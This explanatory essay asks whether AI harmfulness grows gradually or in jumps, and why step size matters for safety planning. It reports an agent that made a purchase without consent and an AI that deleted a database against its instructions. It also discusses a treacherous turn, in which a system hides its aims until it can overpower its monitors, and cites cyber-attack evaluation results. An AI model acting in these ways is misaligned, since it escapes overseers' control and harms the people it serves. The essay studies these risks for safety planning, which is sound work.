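# Does the harmfulness of AI systems grow gradually or suddenly, and why does the size of each step matter for safety?

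## What does it mean for harmfulness to change gradually or suddenly?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often build a series of systems. OpenAI, for example, trained the language models GPT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each more capable than the last. A more capable system can also be more dangerous, either because people misuse it or because it acts against the wishes of the people who run it. AI safety researchers disagree about how this danger grows from one system to the next. Some expect it to rise a little with each system, so that developers meet small problems before large ones. Others think it could stay low for several systems and then jump suddenly, so that nobody could practise on smaller problems first.

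A system's harmfulness is how much harm it could and would do if somebody used or released it. Harmfulness has three parts. Capability is what the system can do. Propensity is what it tends to do, which may be far less than it can do. Access is what it can reach, such as accounts, tools and networks.

Suppose a shop owner has an AI assistant pay the invoices. The assistant has a card with a $200 limit and asks the owner before every payment. The developer might ship a new version that could forge an invoice well enough to fool an accountant. If it has no tendency to forge anything, still asks first and holds the same card, only its capability has changed. Alternatively, the developer might retrain the old version to finish jobs with fewer interruptions, and it begins to pay without asking. Its propensity has then changed, but its skills and card are the same. Or the owner might get tired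 of the limit and connect the assistant to the main account, which holds $50,000. One mistake could then cost up to 250 times as much as before, without any new training.

Real incidents have followed a similar pattern. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own), made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying things. In another case, an AI system deleted an entire database although its instructions ruled out changes to the code. Neither act took much skill, only a tendency to press on and access that nobody had blocked.

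Access can matter even when an AI system's abilities are modest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a narrow capability becomes consequential when it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities may support effective action once someone combines them in a suitable workflow.

Propensity is harder to assess than capability, but researchers can measure it separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures it with questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a model would prefer $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The paper covers four traits, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. It finds that models with similar capabilities but different propensities differ predictably in how well they do tasks. None of the four traits is harmful in itself, so the result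 supports distinguishing propensity from capability but doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

We have only poor measurements of how dangerous AI systems are. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, holds that evaluators must assess a system's propensity to use its dangerous capabilities before they can judge how likely harm is, and it called the science of measuring either capabilities or propensity "nascent". The 2026 edition still calls it "not fully mature" and adds that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. A plot of harmfulness across successive systems therefore connects uncertain points, and a sudden rise may come from a better test rather than a more harmful system.

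### Steps, and the axis beneath them

A development step is the move from one system to its successor. It may involve a new training run, a new training method or, as with the shop's bank account, new access for an otherwise unchanged system. The step size is how much capability or harmfulness changes in that step.

Early discussions sometimes confused this with the change inside a single training run, during which a system starts out useless and learns. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* records an attempt to separate the two. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the real disagreement was whether improvement comes mainly from existing systems moving up their learning curves or from new systems arriving on much steeper ones. His example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. It learned without great breaks, but it was not just the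 older AlphaGo with more training, because its makers had rebuilt the architecture. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied that by a discontinuity she usually meant one system doing much better than a previous one, since a leap during training matters only if the finished system comes out far ahead. Their views are closer than they sound, although Soares also thought that a new system might pass the whole of human knowledge in an afternoon.

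Whether a series of steps looks gradual depends on what the graph's horizontal axis measures. The hypothetical history below has six systems. Effective compute means the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

| System | Effective compute (first system = 1) | Test score | Month finished | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0 | yes |
| B | 10 | 20 | 12 | yes |
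| C | 100 | 30 | 24 | no |
| D | 1,000 | 40 | 36 | no |
| E | 10,000 | 50 | 38 | no |
| F | 100,000 | 60 | 40 | yes |

The progress of these six systems can accurately be described as either gradual or sudden. Plotted against effective compute on a logarithmic scale, the score follows a straight line, with each tenfold increase in compute adding ten points. Plotted against time, the score rises ten points a year for three years and then twenty points in four months, which is six times the earlier pace. The public sees only A, B and F, so it sees a gain of ten points followed by a gain of forty.

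Months can shrink in this way if a developer suddenly buys far more chips, or if AI systems begin to do the research that produces their successors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the second possibility. Capability, F, runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The pace of progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where K is the total stock of computing power, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and ε sets how much extra computing power helps. With ε at one half, four times the research compute only doubles the pace. The factor φ(F) is the productivity of research by AI of capability F, and the model assumes that it rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1.

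Each quarter of the distance from 0 to 1 therefore takes the same amount of research effort, counting the AI systems' own effort. If research compute stays fixed, the quarters take about 49%, 27%, 15% and 9% of the total time. In the model, the stock of compute also doubles every six months, which shortens the later quarters further. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and a smaller one would shorten them less. Google DeepMind is planning for this possibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that progress will be smooth relative to compute and research effort, but not necessarily relative to calendar time, and warns that developers may have very little time to react.

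Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) mentions Tobias Baumann's proposal to measure change in economic time, which adjusts for how fast the economy is growing, or political time, which adjusts for the rate of social change. These measures would suit a question about whether governments can keep up. Measuring change from one release to the next is useful for a similar reason, because most people learn about AI from the products that reach them. AlphaGo's win over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public, though *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* describes it as the result of many years of gradual improvement.

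### Three meanings of "continuous"

Writers on this subject call the transition from early AI to systems far beyond human ability "takeoff" and often ask whether it will be continuous. "Continuous" has at least three meanings.

In mathematics, a function is continuous if you can keep the change in its output as small as you like by making the change in its input small enough. This definition doesn't settle whether the harmfulness of AI grows gradually or suddenly. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that one can model even the most abrupt takeoff as a continuous function with a steep curve. And a series of separate AI systems is a row of points with gaps between them, rather than a curve.

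The meaning that does most of the work in the debate is "on the earlier trend". Barnett, in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly as one would have expected by extrapolating past progress, with no single project lunging ahead of all the others. Barnett obtained this by inverting a definition from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, in which a discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the extrapolated trend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.)

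Many people take "continuous" to imply "slow", but Barnett wanted to keep the two separate. Barnett's example was the generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator. In 2014 GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces; by late 2018 the faces were nearly photographic. No project leapt ahead in those years. Each paper added minor improvements and more computing power, but the improvements came quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, had classified takeoffs only by how long they take: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes, hours or days for a fast one. A takeoff that is fast by this definition can therefore still be continuous in Barnett's sense.

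A smooth takeoff may even bring powerful AI sooner than a sharp one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* explains that in a smooth takeoff, AI is already helping to build better AI along the way, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies it to AI development until near the end. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares smooth but rapid progress to the face of Mount Everest, where the height changes gradually from each point to the next but the slope is still too steep to ski safely.

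### Jumps and trend breaks

Suppose a measure of capability has risen by two points a year, from 10 to 12, 14 and 16. If the next values are 18, 20 and 22, the change is continuous. The measure could depart from this trend in two quite different ways.

- **A jump:** 10, 12, 14, 16, **36**, 38, 40. One step brings twenty points, with no systems in between, and the old slope then resumes from a higher level.
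- **A trend break:** 10, 12, 14, 16, **22**, 28, 34. The slope triples and stays there, but no step towers over the ones that follow it.

AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. The jump above equals ten years of progress. In a real case, computer chess ratings jumped in 2007 by a little more than five years of progress. AI Impacts considers jumps of more than about ten years rare in technology, at least on measures that people care about and have been trying to improve.

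An observer who has seen only the first unusual value often cannot tell whether it is a small jump or a trend break. If the values go from 16 to 22, a next value of 24 would mean a small jump, and 28 would suggest a trend break. This makes it hard to choose a response before the next system arrives.

Whether a change counts as gradual or sudden also depends on which trend one extrapolates. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 doubles at every step, but the last value would look like a leap to someone who had fitted a straight line to the first three. Barnett admits this difficulty, noting that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a careful extrapolation made in 1800 would have failed even though no single invention was responsible.

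Measures that start from zero are also a problem, particularly for harm. The first scooter of a given make raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets these cases aside as common and mostly uninteresting, arguing that an important novelty would also show up in some broader measure that was already changing. That seems reasonable for economic value, but it is less reassuring for harms that have never happened, because their count stays at zero until the first event and nobody may have been tracking the broader measure, if there is one.

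### Where the dispute came from

The modern argument goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. Hanson expected AI to transform the world as industrialisation did, through many inventions by many people. Yudkowsky expected an abrupt change. His *Hard Takeoff* (2008) contrasts an investment that pays a steady return, so that wealth grows linearly (y = mt), with one whose returns are reinvested, so that wealth grows exponentially (dy/dt = my, which gives e^(mt)). An AI that rewrites its own thinking creates a feedback loop like reinvestment. Yudkowsky thought that such a process would either peter out or "go FOOM", meaning explode, and that only an improbably exact law of diminishing returns would hold it to a pace humans could follow. One reader correctly objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't determine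 whether growth is slow or fast. But Yudkowsky had said he wasn't attempting quantitative predictions, and he had other reasons to expect an abrupt change, such as the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and humans.

In an influential reply, *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system will already transform the world. He made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows just under 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double, whereas doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth. Christiano called this scenario "slow" takeoff, and partly to clear up the confusion this caused, Barnett wrote in 2019 that continuous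 does not mean slow.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021, in blog posts and on a chat server, and Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises the exchange. Yudkowsky held that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once somebody has found the right quantity to graph, even if it didn't look gradual at the time by any measure people cared about. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200 a few years later, everything in society changes. Christiano answered the argument from self-improvement by applying the 2018 reasoning again, saying that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Neither persuaded the other, though Alexander reports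 that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The two sides were arguing about capability, using economic output as a proxy. Harmfulness also depends on propensity and access, which can change at different rates from capability and from each other. Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) notes that continuity in one dimension does not in principle imply continuity in another, though researchers who assume the first usually assume the second. Even if Christiano is right that capability grows gradually across a series of systems, the shop owner could still lose $50,000 on the day the assistant got the password.

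## Does the speed of change matter more than continuity?

Instead of connecting the main account all at once, the shop owner could double the assistant's card limit eight times, from $200 to $51,200, which is slightly more than the account holds. If the owner doubles the limit once a month, a bank statement arrives after each increase, and a bad habit that appears at the $800 limit costs at most $800. If the owner makes all eight increases in one afternoon, no statement arrives until the assistant can already spend everything. The increases are the same size in both cases, but in the second the owner learns no more than they would have by handing over the password at the start.

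A smooth rise in the harmfulness of AI systems helps safety planners because developers can test, watch and repair the systems built along the way. But a smooth rise can be so steep that developers never build a system in the middle of it, or replace that system before anybody has learned much from it. Planners are then in roughly the same position as after a sudden jump. For this reason, some people think the rate of change matters more than whether the change is continuous. The rate can be measured per development step or per month, and a developer can alter one without altering the other.

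### A worked example

The following example is only an illustration, because nobody has measured such a curve for harmfulness. Let harmfulness H run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as this kind of system can become) along an S-shaped logistic curve:

H(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx))

Here x measures effective compute on a logarithmic scale, with x = 0 at the point where H is one half. Each increase of 1 in x means ten times as much effective compute. The number k sets the steepness of the curve, but the curve has no jump however large k is.

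Call the stretch from 10% to 90% the middle range. H reaches 0.1 at x = −ln 9/k and 0.9 at x = +ln 9/k, so the middle range is 2 ln 9/k, or 4.39/k, wide. If each system has d more factors of ten than the last, about 4.39/(kd) systems fall inside it. The largest change that one step can bring occurs when the step straddles the midpoint evenly. It equals H(d/2) − H(−d/2), which simplifies to tanh(kd/4). (The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.)

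The table compares a gentle curve, a steep curve and a true jump, in which H goes from 0.05 to 0.95 at a single point.

| Curve | Step size d | Effective compute per step | Systems in the middle range | Largest change in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle (k = 1) | 0.5 | × 3.2 | about 9 | 0.12 |
| Steep (k = 10) | 0.5 | × 3.2 | about 1 | 0.85 |
| Steep (k = 10) | 0.1 | × 1.26 | about 4 | 0.24 |
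| Jump | 0.5 | × 3.2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Jump | 0.1 | × 1.26 | 0 | 0.90 |

With half-factor steps, the steep curve is hardly better than the jump. Its middle range is 0.44 wide and the steps are 0.5 apart, so about one time in eight no system falls within that range. For example, two successive systems at x = −0.25 and x = 0.25 have harmfulness of 8% and 92%. If a system lands exactly on the midpoint, the series runs from under 1% to 50% to over 99%, which gives the developer only one intermediate system to study.

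Real steps can be larger than this. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* puts GPT-3 and GPT-4 a factor of 100 apart. If developers took steps of that size with no systems in between, even the gentle curve could change by 0.46 in one step, and only about two systems would fall in its middle range.

How long each curve's middle range lasts depends on the pace of development. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which the same essay describes, the compute of the largest training run initially grows about tenfold a year, though actual growth may differ. At that pace, the steep curve's middle range lasts about five months, and the gentle curve's lasts more than four years. At double the pace, they last under three months and more than two years.

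Steepness can remove most of the benefit of continuity, but continuity still matters, as the rows with smaller steps show. Smaller steps can restore warning on a steep curve but not on a true jump. When a developer cuts the step from 0.5 to 0.1, the largest change on the steep curve falls from 0.85 to 0.24. Still smaller steps would reduce it further, since it is about kd/4 when steps are small. On the true jump, the largest change stays at 0.90 however small the steps become.

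Smaller steps don't create more time, though. At one order of magnitude a year, steps of half an order of magnitude produce a new system every six months, and steps of a tenth produce one about every five weeks. The steep curve's middle range lasts the same five months even with four systems in it. If studying a system properly takes three months, the developer will have built two more before finishing the study of the first.

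A developer who wants four intermediate systems, with three months for each, needs the middle range to last a year. On the steep curve, the developer can then go no faster than 0.44 factors of ten a year, less than half the pace in the example. The steps have to be small enough that each system resembles the next, and far enough apart that people have time to use what they find.

### A limit on the slope

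Planners therefore need to know how steep the curve can get, and continuity doesn't settle that. Every logistic curve is continuous, but as k grows, the largest change in a half-factor step gets arbitrarily close to 1. Continuity guarantees only that some step is small enough to be safe, not how small it has to be.

Mathematicians have a stronger condition that does the job. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for any two points x and x′,

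|H(x) − H(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

The number L, called the Lipschitz constant, is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input (*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, 2025). On a graph, no line between two points of the curve is steeper than L. For the logistic curve, L is k/4, which is 0.25 for the gentle curve and 2.5 for the steep one.

A planner who knows L can work out a safe step. To keep every change in harmfulness below 0.1, d must be smaller than 0.1/L. The gentle curve allows steps of 0.4, or about two and a half times the effective compute. The steep curve allows steps of 0.04, or about 10% more effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, steps of 0.04 would mean a new system every two weeks, so the planner would probably want a slower pace as well.

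If people argued about L instead of continuity, they would be arguing about how fast harmfulness can rise, a question that at least has a numerical answer.

Engineers already use slope bounds to explore something dangerous step by step. For example, engineers tuning a machine's controller while the machine is running don't know in advance which settings would make it unstable. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, point out that no algorithm can solve this problem without additional assumptions. Their algorithm starts from a setting known to be safe, and relies on a known Lipschitz bound (a limit on the slope) and a cap on the measurement error.

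The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose evaluators measure its harmfulness as 0.02, with an error of at most 0.01, and the acceptable limit is 0.10. In the worst case the true value is 0.03, which leaves 0.07 to spare. If L is 2.5 (the steep curve), the next system can use at most 0.07/2.5 = 0.028 factors of ten more effective compute, or about 7% more. If L is 0.25 (the gentle curve), it can use 0.28 factors of ten more, or about 90%. The safe step therefore depends heavily on L, and a developer who assumes the gentle curve when the steep one is true will go far past it.

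For a machine, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. They also show that most implementations of a popular family of safe-exploration algorithms replaced the proper uncertainty bounds with rules of thumb, which in numerical experiments could lead the algorithms to try unsafe settings. But too much caution can prevent exploration altogether. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that the Lipschitz constant is typically unknown, and that the worst-case value is usually so large that the algorithm can't expand beyond the settings it started with. Similarly, an AI regulator who assumed the worst about L would in effect forbid any worthwhile new system.

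AI developers have neither a physical law for harmfulness nor a trustworthy simulation of it. They could try to estimate the slope from past systems, but the slope can rise sharply between one system and the next. The slope of the logistic curve is kH(1 − H). On the steep curve, it is about 0.1 at 1% harmfulness and 2.5 at the midpoint, which is 25 times as steep. These two points are only 0.46 factors of ten apart, less than one step of half a factor of ten. A developer at 1% who treated the steepest slope seen so far as an upper bound would be wrong by the time the next system was ready.

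Evaluators could do better by looking at the ratios between successive scores. At its low end the logistic curve is close to an exponential, so harmfulness multiplies by about e^(kd) at each step. With k = 10 and steps of 0.1, successive systems might score 0.1%, 0.27%, 0.73% and 2%. These scores are all small, but they nearly triple each time, and evaluators can estimate k from that ratio. But this works only if the tests can detect harmfulness of a fraction of a percent and the curve keeps its shape. With steps of 0.5, the scores might be 0.01%, 1.5% and 69%, and evaluators would get at most one measurable warning.

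A slope bound also applies only to the variable it is defined over. If L limits how fast harmfulness rises with effective compute, it doesn't limit how much harmfulness rises when the shop owner connects the bank account. Planners would need a separate limit for each kind of development step, including new access.

### The case for putting continuity first

Barnett took nearly the opposite view in 2019, arguing that how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) matters less than whether a single project breaks from earlier trends and gains highly unusual capabilities. Barnett's main example was an AI system that hides its aims. It might behave well while it is weak and people can still modify it, then turn on them once it is strong enough. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. If the system is suddenly far stronger than everything else,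 its makers have to get its aims right the first time. But if each system is only slightly stronger than the last, it can't overpower all the earlier ones combined, including those that monitor it, and people can shut down the systems that misbehave. Barnett thought failures in such a world would look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista, than a sudden takeover.

This is a good argument, and it depends on how strong each system is compared with its surroundings rather than on the number of months between systems. But critics replied that a system too weak to win has no reason to rebel. It could keep behaving well and subtly influence the design of its successors, until the systems with bad aims together outweighed the rest. Barnett answered that some system would try too early and fail, and that developers would learn from the failure. That may be true, but then the time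 between systems matters again, because somebody has to notice the failed attempt, understand it and correct the next generation before it arrives.

Some alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) go further than Barnett and think that jumps determine which research agendas can work, while elapsed time has very little influence. For example, a trusted AI system could supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, and so on. A jump breaks this chain because it leaves a supervisor far weaker than the system it supervises. A fast but continuous rise need not break it, since the supervisors are AI systems too and might keep up.

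*takes on takeoff* includes this among a list of reasons for caring about discontinuities, but gives most weight to a related one, that safety techniques which work before a jump may stop working after it. Success with the earlier systems could then create a false sense of security. The same list includes the possibility of having little or even "negative" time between a warning shot and the catastrophe it should have warned of. (A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is coming.)

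Kulveit adds that developers can stop if change is continuous. In his example, they keep testing a model on tasks that would reveal a talent for deception. He thinks that, if continuity holds, the model can't go from being really bad at deception to killing everyone in one training step. The developers would notice its deception improving faster and could slow down or halt.

Whether this follows depends on what counts as a step. A training run consists of many small updates, and a developer can pause between them to run tests, so the steps can be tiny even on a steep curve. But continuity doesn't guarantee small steps between one finished system and the next, as the move from 8% to 92% in the worked example shows. Kulveit's argument therefore holds only if the slope is bounded or developers test frequently during training.

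The disagreement is clearer in an extreme case, where a new learning algorithm takes a system from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours of training. Sceptics ask why it would matter in practice that the rise was continuous. Defenders of the distinction reply that the developer can choose whether to continue training past roughly human level. A developer who tests only the finished system has no chance to stop, but hourly tests would give 24, provided that each test takes less than an hour and someone has arranged in advance for a bad result to halt the run. The defenders are right that continuity gives the developer an opportunity that a jump would not. But at this speed, the developer can use it only by preparing everything beforehand, and would have no time to work out what a surprising result means.

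In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit guesses that intuitions about continuity come more from how people do maths than from specific observations, and that most researchers won't change their minds much over individual data points. If so, it may be more productive to ask researchers what slope and step size they expect than to ask whether change will be continuous. Two people who disagree about continuity might still agree that harmfulness could rise from 10% to 90% within half a factor of ten of effective compute, and would then have reason to want many of the same precautions.

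### What continuity leaves open

Soares's view is that new AI systems may arrive on much steeper curves. He compared such a curve to the quality of Google's search engine, which rose very steeply between not working and working at least a little. Whether progress literally jumps may matter little to his concern, since he would have just as much reason to worry even if someone proved that no curve in AI development is mathematically discontinuous.

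Continuity also doesn't make a curve easy to predict. The graph of a function that rounds every number to the nearest whole number is a staircase. It jumps at every step, but anyone who has seen three steps can predict the fourth. The logistic curve has no jumps, yet it is hard to extrapolate from points on only one side of its midpoint. A planner would be better off with the staircase, at least if the steps were small.

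Barnett could reply that "continuous" was never meant in the mathematical sense, and that a curve which rises sharply after a long flat stretch has left its earlier trend. But whether it has left the trend depends on the scale of the graph. If H is the logistic function, then ln(H/(1 − H)) equals kx, a straight line. On that scale the steep curve stays on trend from 1% to 99%, even though a half-factor step can take harmfulness from 8% to 92%. An observer who found the right scale early could use it to forecast the rise, but finding it afterwards would only show that the disaster was continuous.

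### Capability growth and safeguard growth

Rapid change is dangerous mainly when the safeguards don't keep up. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki express this as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Control here means the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrain and interrupt the AI systems in use. If the consequential capabilities of those systems grow faster than control, the gap between the two widens, whether or not capability ever jumps. From one system to the next, the gap changes by the gain in capability minus the gain in control.

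Smooth growth in capability can cause control to fail even where a sudden jump would not. Suppose, for illustration, that capability starts at 10 and rises by 3 a year, control starts at 8 and rises by 2 a year, and control fails once the gap between them reaches 5. The gap starts at 2 and widens by 1 a year, so control fails after three years. If capability instead jumps by 2.5 overnight and then stays constant, the gap rises to 4.5, just under the limit, and then shrinks as safeguards improve.

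The example assumes a common scale for capability and control, which doesn't exist. The Sienickis acknowledge this and treat the formula as a way of organising questions. They warn that a single score for control could hide an inadequate safeguard if others improved. They also point out that the direction of change doesn't settle whether a system is safe, since a widening gap may stay within an acceptable margin for some time, and a constant gap may already be too large. The formula therefore can't show that capability is outpacing control today, but it does show that someone can worry about losing control without predicting a jump.

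The timing of changes is a separate question from their size. Let τ_capability be the typical interval between consequential changes to the systems in use, and τ_response the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. If τ_capability is shorter than τ_response, responses arrive late. This happened with the tenth-factor steps, where a new system came every five weeks and took three months to study. A late response isn't always a failure, because existing restrictions may already cover the new system, or the developer may delay its release until the response is ready. The size of each change also matters, since one large change a year might need more safeguards than anyone can prepare, while ten trivial updates a month may need no new ones.

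### Which plans depend on step size and which on time

The answers to some planning questions depend almost entirely on step size, meaning how much one system differs from the next. These questions include whether the results of testing one system can be trusted for the next, whether an older AI system can monitor a newer one, and how far below the dangerous level a developer must stop. Waiting a year between the two systems does not change the answers unless people use the year to bridge the difference, for example by building an intermediate system or developing a test that works on both.

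Other plans need months or years, however small the steps are. Legislatures have to pass laws, companies have to repair vulnerable software, and universities have to train researchers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades. They argue that safety researchers today don't know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may turn out to be useless. During a slow takeoff, researchers could see what they were dealing with, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, and the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds.

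These are guesses, and the larger one assumes that people would recognise the danger as imminent. That requires systems alarming enough to convince people but weak enough that people survive them, so step size matters here too. But the general point seems right, because many more people can join the work in ten years than in ten weeks.

On this basis, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend that people generally push for a slow takeoff where they can influence its speed, but that safety researchers generally concentrate on fast takeoffs. Little other work would get done in a fast takeoff, so each extra contribution would count for more. Researchers can therefore prepare for a fast takeoff while thinking it undesirable, or even unlikely.

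In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander similarly argues that the slower people expect the takeoff to be, the less they should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should build the capacity to steer government and corporate policy. This advice is based on how long the takeoff lasts. But if a slow takeoff contains one large jump, people still have to get the technical details of the system beyond the jump right in advance, whatever governments have done in the meantime.

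How quickly AI affects the world may also matter, rather than how quickly it becomes capable. *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that many people who aren't particularly worried about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will transform the real world very slowly. They could accept that capability will rise steeply and still expect harmfulness to rise gradually, because AI systems' lack of access to money, machinery and other systems would limit the harm they could do. On that view, the pace at which businesses and governments grant this access deserves at least as much attention as the pace of training.

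Plans that use AI to make AI safer need both small steps and time. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI systems speed up the development of still more capable ones. In the other, people use AI systems they can already trust to improve safety research, risk evaluation and the ability to hold development back. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop.

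Carlsmith thinks a pause would work best in a "sweet spot", where AI systems are strong enough to improve safety radically but not yet able to disempower humanity, given the precautions against it. If developers can pause for only a limited time, pausing there would achieve more than pausing earlier, because the AI systems could do much of the safety work. Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot exists, or that people could stay in it for long. He also grants that there is good reason to be sceptical of anyone who races towards disaster while promising to stop at the last moment.

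Suppose the sweet spot is half an order of magnitude wide. At one order of magnitude a year, development passes through it in six months, and a pause could extend that to several years. But the pause helps only if a developer builds a system within the sweet spot. A developer who takes steps of a full order of magnitude has an even chance of skipping it, going from a system too weak to help much to one too dangerous to use.

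## Why might harmfulness jump even if AI improves smoothly?

The worked example simply assumed a steep curve. Whether planners should worry about one depends on what could make harmfulness rise that fast while the technology improves at an ordinary pace. People who expect a sudden rise usually have one of five mechanisms in mind.

### Tasks that need many steps

Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps, and a mistake on any of them ruins it. If an AI system gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the attack with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time. A tester who measures accuracy on single steps would see only a modest improvement, while one who counts completed attacks would see the system go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding.

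Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask instead how long a task a system can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that the system completes with probability s has about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. For an even chance of success, that is about 7 steps at 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate therefore makes the task about ten times longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relation to explain why the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially: errors typically fall as a power law in training compute, and training compute has itself grown exponentially.

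Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of a person's work. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and its Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack, in 3 attempts out of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 attempts out of 10. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, doubling the completions in this way would take a rise in per-step reliability from only 96.3% to 98.4%. (With ten attempts each, some of the difference may be luck, and the simulated network had no active defenders.)

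However, the change is less abrupt than the 50-step example suggests. For the chance of finishing a 50-step attack to rise from 10% to 90%, the error rate per step has to fall more than twentyfold, from 4.5% to 0.2%. A 500-step attack needs about the same proportional fall, but later. If each tenfold increase in effective compute halved the error rate, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 4.4 tenfold increases, as many as for the gentle curve in the worked example. To match the steep curve, each tenfold increase would have to cut the error rate about a thousandfold.

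Evaluators can also measure the per-step success rate in advance. If a system gets 97% of steps right, they can calculate that it would complete a 50-step attack about 22% of the time, and that halving its errors would raise this to 47%. This is a strong objection to the idea that progress on many-step tasks would surprise anyone. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant, and that a single error is fatal. Real systems depart from these assumptions in ways that can make the true completion rate higher or lower than the estimate.

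*h1* (2025) tested a language model on chains of school mathematics problems. The model solved 83% of single problems, so at that rate it should have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 20%. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in 19 models tested on long jobs that involve calls to other software. The success rate on chains of 20 subtasks was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the rates for the separate subtasks. One possible reason is that the chains were effectively shorter than 20 steps, since successful runs typically took only about 14 calls.

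Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy can also fall during a task, because a model makes more mistakes when its input includes its earlier ones. In one of their tests, the best model was almost perfect on the first step but completed 15 steps without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem.

In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent runs the same risk of failure at every point in a task. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) withdraws this model after Gus Hamilton's analysis showed that the risk falls as the task goes on. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task, the old model gives it a 0.1% chance of finishing a ten-hour task, while the new model gives it about 6%. For a six-minute task, the new model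 lowers the estimate from 93% to 84%.

Ord's correction also makes the rise more gradual. Under the new model, the length of task that agents complete half the time has to grow about 170-fold, rather than 22-fold, for success on a given task to go from 10% to 90%. But Ord warns that two models that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability. Evaluators may therefore be able to forecast roughly when a harmful task will become possible, but not when AI systems will do it reliably.

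### Systems that wait until they can win

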